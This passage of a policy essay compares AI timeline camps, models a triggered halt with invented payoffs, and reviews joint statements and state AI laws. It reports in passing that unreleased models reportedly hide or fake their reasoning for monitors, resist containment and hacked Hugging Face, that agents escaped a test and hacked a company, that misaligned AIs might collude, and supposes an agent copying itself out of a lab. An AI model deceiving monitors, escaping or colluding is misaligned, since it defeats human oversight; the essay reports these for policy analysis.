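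Kapoor and Narayanan consider most such measures "extraordinary". In their view, a measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger its justification has to be. A halt imposed by emergency decree would meet all three, while one passed by Congress after public hearings would meet only the first two, so their argument against it is weaker.

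Supporters of a halt acknowledge that it would have drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which presents a draft treaty, says that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and that inspections could leak sensitive information, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

A second dispute concerns nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain the most capable models. Governments can partly control nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no similar constraint, since the main techniques are public and a rival state can match the best models within months. To keep models from spreading, governments would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they would face pressure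 to tighten the rules each time the technology improved. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite encryption software, which the US government once restricted for export in case criminals used it. The government later gave up, and encryption now protects banking and online shopping.

Kokotajlo's team does not want to ban open models while leaving the large companies alone, and it thinks almost nobody else does. It expects those companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, so it would restrict them and seek treaties between governments. The two sides are closer on some smaller measures. Kapoor and Narayanan call American export controls on chips a "modest intervention" and think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

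The two groups disagree more deeply about what would keep people safe. Kapoor and Narayanan prioritise resilience. They want to help hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their own software, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that fewer people can obtain the ingredients of a biological weapon. Those measures would be useful on any timeline, even against attackers who don't use AI. Kokotajlo's team has no obvious reason to oppose them, but doubts that they would be enough. It argues that there is no defence if the defender's AI and the attacker's AI are both misaligned, because the two systems might make a deal with each other. The team therefore thinks alignment is indispensable for strong AGI, while Kapoor and Narayanan consider it helpful but expect much of the protection to come from other kinds of control.

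### What a year did to the forecasts

The authors expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with AI still unable to "independently discover new science". In November 2026, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that this was the second Millennium Prize problem solved by AI that year. The authors were describing a world in which discovery was still a human job, which no longer describes mathematics well. Someone could still defend the forecast by stressing the word "independently", since Alpoge worked with Claude, or by saying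 that mathematics is not a science.

The AI 2027 authors have also abandoned the forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Their views moved quickly:

- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75%.
- In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with such a system would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
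- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their timelines had become only slightly shorter.
- On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

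The main reason for the last change was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

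The other side published a new statement on the same day. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think institutions will slow its effects. They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI take only the obstacles seriously. The "missing quadrant" contains people who take both seriously. In medicine, for example, they would ask how to make clinical trials faster, since AI can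 speed up drug discovery without shortening the years that testing takes.

Kapoor and colleagues can also explain the mathematical results while keeping most of their view. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to verify and what it can do on open-ended tasks. Mathematics is easy to verify because a computer can check a proof line by line. When they gave AI agents open-ended research to do, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The distinction is reasonable, but it is less reassuring than it would have been a year ago because, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, whether or not an agent can write an acceptable paper by itself.

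### Did the policies depend on the forecasts?

Most of the policies the groups agreed on still make sense, even though the forecasts they shared were wrong. The case for whistleblower protection does not depend on AI being unable to prove theorems, and alignment is still unsolved. The warning against letting AI control critical systems applies even more strongly to more capable systems.

Point 10, that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, is less secure. The authors were thinking of a tool that people would hand tasks to gradually, as they came to trust it. Kokotajlo's team could still want hospitals to use today's models while opposing the training of stronger ones. But companies pay for the next model partly with revenue from the last, so in practice it is hard to separate using current models from training stronger ones.

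The forecasts mattered most in judging whether the shared policies were enough. In November 2025, both sides expected several more years of normal technology. Audits and government hiring looked like a sensible use of those years, and a decision about a halt could wait. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, an office that Congress creates that year will still be hiring staff. The policies would be as worthwhile as before, but the short-timelines side would no longer consider them enough.

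News about unreleased models has made two of the policies more urgent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies. The sources were anonymous, and some may have hoped to slow their employers down, but in the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having such models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

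If the strongest models stay inside the companies, rules that apply only at release will not cover them. The audits during training in point 8 would, and so would the disclosures in point 11. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could keep their theory intact by calling a company's internal use of a model a kind of deployment. But many of the groups they rely on for leverage, such as customers, courts and regulators of particular industries, have little influence over a model used only inside the company that built it.

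### An example with invented payoffs

A small calculation shows why the two camps agree on audits, why they disagree about a halt, and what compromise might be possible. Suppose they score four policies, with zero for doing nothing. Each policy has one score if strong AGI arrives soon and another if it does not. The short-timelines camp gives a 60% chance that it arrives soon, and the long-timelines camp gives 5%. Each camp multiplies the two scores by its own probabilities and adds the results. Audits score 10 if strong AGI arrives soon and 2 if it does not, so the short-timelines camp gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

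| Policy | Strong AGI soon | Not soon | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Halt now | 40 | −15 | 18 | −12.25 |
| Halt if an agreed warning sign appears | 30 | −1 | 17.6 | 0.55 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Audits are better than doing nothing under both short and long timelines, so a person can support them without giving any probabilities. This is useful because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have no sound basis, and they would probably refuse to do a calculation that depends on such estimates.

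The camps disagree about the immediate halt. It is better than doing nothing only for someone who puts the chance of strong AGI soon above about 27%. Someone who puts it at 5% will not support a halt, however much goodwill she has, because she is nearly certain that it would lose 15 points and achieve nothing.

The triggered halt has a positive score for both camps. Its scores are based on two assumptions about the warning sign. If strong AGI is coming soon, the sign appears in time in three cases out of four, so the policy scores three quarters of 40, or 30. If strong AGI is not coming soon, a false alarm occurs in one case out of fifteen, so the policy scores a fifteenth of −15, or −1. Anyone who thinks the probability that strong AGI is coming soon is above about 3% would prefer this policy to nothing, and anyone who puts it between about 13% and 58% would rank this policy first of the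 four.

The condition widens agreement because the long-timelines camp commits itself only to what it would want anyway. If the sign appears, someone who started at 5% should raise her estimate to about 37%, because the sign is much more common when strong AGI is close. That puts her above the 27% threshold, so she would favour a halt on her own figures. She can make the promise today without accepting her opponents' forecast, and she expects she will probably never have to keep it.

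### Why the short-timelines camp may want more

In the example, the first camp still slightly prefers an immediate halt, by 18 points to 17.6. If no sign appears, its estimate falls from 60% to about 29%, just above the threshold, so it would still want a halt, but the agreement would not provide one.

How hard this camp holds out depends largely on how much it trusts the sign. If the sign appeared in time in 90% of the dangerous cases, the triggered halt would be worth 21.2 to the first camp, well above the immediate halt. At 50% it would be worth only 11.6. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them, so a sign that relies on reading a model's reasoning might fail when it is most needed. Governments and companies might also break their promise to halt once a halt became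 expensive.

The long-timelines camp worries that the sign will give a false alarm. By its figures, the triggered halt is worth supporting only if the chance of a false alarm is below about one in ten. It therefore wants the sign to be less sensitive, while the short-timelines camp wants it to be more sensitive. A better measurement would help both camps, and they might agree on one more easily than on a date for strong AGI.

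New evidence can also increase disagreement between the camps. After the forecasts of November 2026, a member of the first camp might well have moved from 60% to 90%. The immediate halt would then be worth 34.5 to her and the triggered one 26.9, so the compromise would now seem like a significant sacrifice, when before she was giving up almost nothing.

The example is too optimistic in giving both camps the same payoffs. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions would hold back the technology for long. If they thought a halt was worth only 10 points even with strong AGI close, because rivals would catch up within months, they would support it only at a probability above 60%. Better timeline forecasts alone would not settle this disagreement about how much a halt is worth.

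### Choosing the sign and preparing for it

Whether the November 2026 figures would have triggered a halt depends on how the trigger was worded. Suppose the camps had agreed a year earlier to halt when a frontier company's progress reached twice its historical pace. METR's central estimate for Anthropic would have met that condition. If the agreement had instead required AI alone to double the pace, Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7 would have fallen short. METR also said it would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, so the camps could still have disputed whether the first condition was met. The agreement would need to name the organisation that does the measuring and state how certain that organisation must be.

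Recursive self-improvement is a promising subject for such a trigger because Narayanan and Kapoor have said that it would make their view more likely to be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of its effects. The common ground essay also promised further joint work on measurements that would help show which of the two futures is arriving. Even if both sides agreed on a measurement, they might not agree on how to respond to it. In the statement about their planned tests, Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who make slowing AI the main way to keep society safe.

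A triggered halt also requires preparation, because a government has to know where advanced chips are to stop companies from training on them. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh proposes a registry of these chips' locations and owners. He also proposes equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could then keep earning money from their existing models during a halt, which should lower its cost. Marsh is much less sure about export controls, which might give the United States more time for safety work or might make it less willing to reach a deal with China. So even people who share short timelines can disagree about whether a policy helps or harms.

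In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while they acquire the staff, information and flexible legal powers to regulate well later. Their list includes reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and tests before release, so it overlaps a good deal with the common ground essay. They argue that optimists and pessimists should agree on building this capacity even if they disagree about how to use it. Their argument does require some agreement on timelines, because it assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years. It also assumes that the need for stronger rules will become clear in time to act, which people who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 have reason to doubt.

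*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) offers 23 "low-regret" recommendations. It responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. One recommendation is that the United States and China jointly develop guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and prepare ways to verify them. Another is that Congress ensure companies can build data centres in America. Rose, who campaigns to halt the construction of data centres, would strongly oppose the second, and a better forecast of strong AGI would be unlikely to change his mind.

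## What can groups with opposed values sign together?

Audits and conditional halts can bring together people who disagree about AI timelines. They do less for people who disagree about who should hold power or what a good life is, because measurements won't settle those disagreements. Since 2023, campaigners have tried the simpler approach of writing a text and asking such people to sign it. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, have both signed two of these texts. People who expect AI to kill everyone and people who want companies to build it as fast as possible have signed another.

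### Saying less to gain signers

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, initiated the statement, according to the organisers' page for the Future of Life Institute's later *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). CAIS hoped that such a short statement would make the fear easier to voice and show experts how many others shared it.

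The sentence contains no policy, so a chief executive who wanted light rules could sign it, and so could a researcher who wanted the pause in AI training that an open letter had called for two months earlier. This is the reverse of an incompletely theorized agreement, because the signers share a reason and leave the action open. Someone who wanted strict rules because of discrimination, but thought extinction far-fetched, had no reason to sign. The sentence also leaves out misuse and misinformation, which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, mentioned in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* as immediate risks that people should deal with at the same time as extinction risk.

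The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked for more in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and control it, and with "strong public buy-in". Signers did not have to give their reasons. They included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry.

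The organisers seem to have recruited the best-known signers before most people heard of the statement. One commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, who had been circulating the statement in secret, thought some of the major names had already been secured by then. Another compared the process to how scientific bodies write position statements, revising the wording until no signer has a major objection. This produces a text that every signer can tolerate, though it may differ from what any of them most wants.

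Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signers soon after the statement's launch. He thought any reasonable version of the ban it calls for would not substantially affect AI development over the next few years. That made the ban easy to support for anyone who thought superintelligence was far off. Supporting it is less comfortable now that Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because someone would soon have to decide which training runs count as developing superintelligence.

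### "Broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in"

The two conditions for lifting the ban leave most of the decision open, though they sound demanding. Suppose a company presents a design for a superintelligence that it says people can control. Of 1,000 AI researchers who study the design, 850 think it is perfectly safe, and 150 think there is a one in ten chance that it escapes control. In most votes 85% would be a landslide, but the researchers' average estimate of the chance of losing control is 1.5%, which is a lot if the result could be extinction. The signers have not said whether consensus means a large majority or the absence of serious dissent.

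The signers of the 2025 statement have not said who the scientists are either. The people who understand such a design best may work for the company that wants to build it. A group that included economists and social scientists might judge the technology safe to operate but dangerous to introduce. The parties to the Montreal Protocol avoided this kind of argument by setting up expert panels and a voting rule in the treaty. The signers of the statement would have to negotiate both after the ban was in place, when companies with a finished design would be pressing for an answer.

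The signers did not specify which public must give "strong public buy-in." A superintelligence built in California would affect people in India, who have no vote there. Buy-in could mean a poll, an act of Congress or a referendum, and these can produce different results. The signers also left open whether the public could change its mind once the system existed.

I suspect the vagueness is partly what made the statement possible.

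A safety researcher might welcome superintelligence once someone solves alignment, while a religious signer might never accept a machine that surpasses human beings. They can still sign the same call for a ban, as long as it doesn't specify when the ban should end.

### How ninety people approved 33 principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the conditional ban almost word for word, as one of 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability. According to NBC News in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, FLI convened the drafters, who included a teachers' union (the American Federation of Teachers), the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The drafters wrote the declaration in several workshops, and a larger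 group ratified it in New Orleans in late January 2026.

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a meeting whose guests, about 90 in all, did not know who else was coming until they arrived. FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, had noticed that corporate interests dominated other meetings because of their size and money. This was a change for FLI, whose 2017 principles for AI research had the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Leaving out the companies made agreement easier, but the organisations that would have to obey the rules had no part in writing them. One industry leader, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, has since signed.

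Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of those present. That is impressive for such a mixed group, although FLI had chosen the guests. But most of them could still have disliked something on the list. About five of the 90 people in the room could have objected to each of the 33 principles, for a total of about 165 objections. If these were spread evenly, there would be almost two per person.

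In the PDF version of the declaration, signers agree only with "the spirit of" the principles. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) alone signs the preamble, which explains why the principles matter and describes a corporate "race to replace" human beings. By not requiring others to endorse the preamble, FLI met Maritain's condition that nobody should ask the signers why they agreed.

Some signers added reasons or reservations. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American labour movement, published a supplement asking for stronger collective bargaining rights and a say for workers in AI research. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". These notes show where a signer may later disagree with the others.

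The declaration's website counts 908 people and 313 organisations as signers, but the published names include duplicates and a sports photography site alongside national unions. Nguyen's article first listed the AFL-CIO itself, on FLI's information, and later corrected this to the Tech Institute, a separate entity. Attending the New Orleans meeting evidently did not mean signing, since the organisers' page also includes staff of the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, and neither is among the endorsing organisations that FLI published with its poll.

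### Two principles, three sets of reasons

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Michael Toscano and Anthony Aguirre, whose reasons can be compared with those of the unions. Toscano works at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and his talk of "the human person" and "the common good" echoes Catholic social teaching. Aguirre is a physicist who runs FLI and writes about the danger of losing control of AI. The signers mostly explained why they supported the declaration as a whole, so matching their reasons to particular principles takes some inference.

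| Principle | Religious conservative | Trade unionist | AI safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI | Silicon Valley is trying to supplant the human person and the family (Toscano) | Work is essential to human dignity, and workers should help decide when employers use AI (AFL-CIO Tech Institute) | People could lose the ability to monitor, understand or control AI that improves itself (Aguirre) |
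| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI | AI should serve the good of the family (Toscano) | Schools need common-sense guardrails to protect pupils (Randi Weingarten, American Federation of Teachers) | Companies have rushed out systems that have already harmed children (Aguirre) |

The first principle, "Humans should choose", is abstract and leaves open which humans, so the groups that agree on it would probably disagree about how to apply it. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system assign nurses' shifts, with a manager who can overrule it or switch it off. This meets Aguirre's concern, because a human remains in control, but not the union's, because that human is the manager and the nurses had no say. Toscano might not mind the shifts but object strongly if the hospital used the same system to counsel dying patients.

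The second principle is more specific, and the agreement on it looks stronger. All three signers would oppose a chatbot that tells a lonely twelve-year-old it will miss her if she logs off. They might still disagree about a patient, friendly AI tutor. A teachers' union has reason to oppose one that replaces teachers, even if no child grows attached to it, while a conservative parent who teaches her children at home might want one. But these disputes are about borderline cases, and a legislature could ban the worst chatbots without resolving them.

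Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, which CAIS backs, has an even shorter text and equally varied signers. It asks the public to support a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. Three YouTube creators each gave a different reason for signing. Joseph's Machines cited the AI agents that escaped a test and hacked a company in July 2026, Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation.

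These reasons all support the same sentence, but they don't all support the same treaty. A treaty that stopped companies from training stronger models, but let them keep selling the current ones, would address much of the first signer's concern. It would do little about misinformation, which current models can produce. Its effect on the environment would depend on whether companies built fewer data centres or used the same number for other work.

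### What the pollsters asked

FLI also sponsored a survey to show that the principles were popular outside the meeting. Tavern Research questioned 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% preferred a "pro-human" vision of AI and 10% preferred fast development with light rules. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 89% preferred the pro-human vision, as did 73% of Donald Trump's.

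The wording helped produce that margin. In FLI's summary, the first option offered humans in charge, no concentration of power, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. Someone who cared about only one of these had a reason to choose it. The second option offered fast progress, few heavy rules, safety through engineering and testing, and markets deciding what works. It did not mention new medicines, cheaper services or competition with China, the benefits supporters of fast development usually promise.

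Respondents also rated single principles, which tells us more:

| Principle | Agree |
|---|---|
| Humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI | 85% |
| Powerful AI must have an off switch | 83% |
| Executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or prohibited systems aimed at children | 77% |
| Chatbots should undergo safety tests before release | 74% |
| Superintelligence should be prohibited until the two conditions are met | 69% |

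Only 9% disagreed with the prohibition, and 22% took neither side. The questions mentioned no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when none are given. The stated margin of error is ±4.7 points, compared with about ±3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The poll was therefore roughly as precise as a random sample of 435 people, presumably because the pollsters had to weight some answers heavily. A lead of 80 to 10 is still far larger than either margin.

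The poll is good evidence that Trump and Harris voters both like the idea of human control, but much weaker evidence of what they would give up for it. It also shows how hard "strong public buy-in" would be to establish, because a company could commission its own poll that mentions the benefits and leaves out the dangers.

### Agreeing on an opponent

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls the company "not a safe AI company" and has a still wider range of signers. They include Nate Soares; Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideologies that Torres sees behind the race for superintelligence; Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. About 430 people had signed by the following evening,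 according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026).

The text is three sentences long, and its wording explains much of this agreement. The first sentence accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. To accept this, a signer only has to believe that the company is inconsistent. Soares thinks the warning is true and the race is wrong, but an accelerationist who thinks the warning is false and the race is fine can still object to the hypocrisy. Even the word "reckless" applies to the company's attempt "to amass power", not to building AI.

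The second sentence accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that covers two opposite complaints. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS was complaining about efforts to weaken AI safety bills. Accelerationists generally complain that large AI companies want rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

In the third sentence, the signers ask people to reject the company's bid for power, without saying how. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a different version, in which the signers want to "curb Anthropic's political influence". Those words are not in the published statement and may come from an earlier draft. In the same release, Aguirre called for binding legislation to make Anthropic's competitors stop pursuing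 self-improving AI too. Verdon's movement wants AI as soon as possible, so the accelerationists probably would not have signed a statement that demanded such a law.

Hendrycks said that the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all recognise the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. Some also have a commercial interest, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI and now runs another AI company. Dario Amodei had himself written in September that self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Safety-minded people at Anthropic would answer the signers that someone will build the technology anyway, and that a careful company should be among the first. The signers did not have to agree on a reply, since they were judging the company and not proposing a policy for the industry.

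### Are these texts too vague to matter?

Sunstein's distinction between particulars and abstractions helps to show what each text would settle if a government acted on it.

| Text | Particular | Abstract or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Nothing | What making extinction a "global priority" requires |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A ban | When the ban starts to apply and when it ends |
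| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Labels on AI content, tests for chatbots, no legal personhood for AI | Human control, liberty, shared prosperity |
| Team Human, 2026 | An international slowdown | How much to slow, and which systems |
| MisAnthropic Statement, 2026 | A verdict on one company | What anyone should do about it |

About twelve of the declaration's 33 principles, counted generously, are specific enough for a court to judge. Most of these concern harm from products already on sale, or who pays for it. The principles on wealth and freedom are much vaguer. The Progressive Democrats of America and Steve Bannon can agree that people should share AI's benefits "broadly" because the declaration does not mention taxes.

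Critics object that such texts propose no workable policy, and that a list of 33 demands combines subjects that have little to do with each other. A ban on superintelligence has no obvious link to a rule that an AI financial adviser must disclose conflicts of interest. The principles can also conflict. Pre-development review and heavy liability are easier for large companies to afford than small ones, so they could strengthen monopolies, which the declaration also opposes. The declaration does not rank its principles, so it gives no guidance on choosing between them.

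The organisers reply that a movement has to start somewhere. Mowshowitz, who supported the 2025 statement, argued that it could create common knowledge without asking for a particular policy. Weingarten described the declaration as the mission statement of a coalition of political opponents. She argued that her union could press for child safety on its own, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, churches and people from the opposing party joined in. Participants in New Orleans repeatedly told Javorsky that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got AI wrong.

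This is a reasonable defence of a founding document. The long list also gives each group something it badly wants, which a single sentence about extinction could not do. But Weingarten's argument works only if the groups support one another's demands when a bill appears, and signing "the spirit of" 33 principles does not oblige them to.

Aguirre is also one of five co-founders of a more lasting effort, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. It plans to coordinate policy, campaigns and work with countries other than the United States and China, and it wants to design its own "safe, open, and fair" AI systems. Its steering committee consists of FLI, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, the consultancy Ergo Impact and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. None of them is a union or a church, so the groups that made the declaration unusual have less of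 a role in running the coalition. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable, might also be wary of the coalition's plan to build more AI systems.

In September 2026 FLI organised a Pro-Human Assembly. The planned speakers included Bannon, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Archbishop of San Francisco and a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Their messages differed. Bannon accused "oligarchs" of lying about the dangers of acceleration, while Weingarten hoped that Democratic politicians would promise to give safety the same priority as innovation.

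Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, was also due to speak. She told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of a bill to protect children online. Such an offer would test the coalition more than any of its texts has, because it would give one group what it wants in return for abandoning the other groups. Garcia has said she would refuse, but the declaration does not require the other signers to refuse.

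## Have these coalitions changed the law?

In June 2026 the White House proposed the trade that Megan Garcia refused, offering to support federal laws on children's online safety if Congress would override state laws on AI. By then a mixed coalition had been defeating attempts to pass such an override for a year. The coalition has had less success passing its own rules. Congress has passed no binding safety law for the most capable models, and sponsors of the state laws that did pass had to give up the strictest parts.

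### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This was a strong form of preemption, because the bill offered almost no federal rules to replace the state ones. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause. In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the clause into a condition on federal broadband money.

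The clause's opponents had little in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep enforcing their laws on deepfakes and scams. Seventeen Republican governors defended states' right to govern themselves. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and AI safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate the largest developers. Steve Bannon also campaigned against the clause. They could all oppose it without agreeing on how states should use the power they kept.

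Cruz tried to split them at the end of June by agreeing with Blackburn to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But exempt laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which critics said would make the exemption nearly worthless. Blackburn withdrew from the deal about a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

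That vote count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the clause voted to remove it once the deal had failed. The Democrats had 47 votes and needed four Republicans, so the outcome depended on a handful of senators.

Republican leaders tried again that November, hoping to use the annual defence bill, as Quinlan (2025) describes in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress left preemption out of that bill as well. In an executive order signed on 11 December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

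An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and on states' need for federal money. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). As of the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws.

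### What the state bills gave up

A mixed coalition also backed California's SB 1047. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did some academics who feared it would discourage the release of open models.

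Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, weakened it in August 2024 to win over critics. He dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, arguing that it regulated models by their size and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

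Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener built SB 53 around similar ideas. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

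After the legislature passed New York's RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated similar cuts that brought it close to SB 53. She signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for who is covered | Model cost over $100 million to train | Revenue over $500 million for the strictest duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Revenue over $500 million |
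| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The largest loss was the ban on releasing a dangerous model. Both surviving laws require a company to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks and follow it, but the company decides what goes in the plan. A developer with a weak plan may therefore find it easier to comply than one with an ambitious plan. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries matter now that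 some of the strongest models are unreleased.

These duties required fairly little new work from the large companies. Most had already published safety plans, and several had accepted similar duties in the European Union's code of practice.

### Whose incidents count?

SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but theft of a model's files or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. If an AI agent copied itself out of a laboratory and hurt nobody, the company would not have to report it on either ground.

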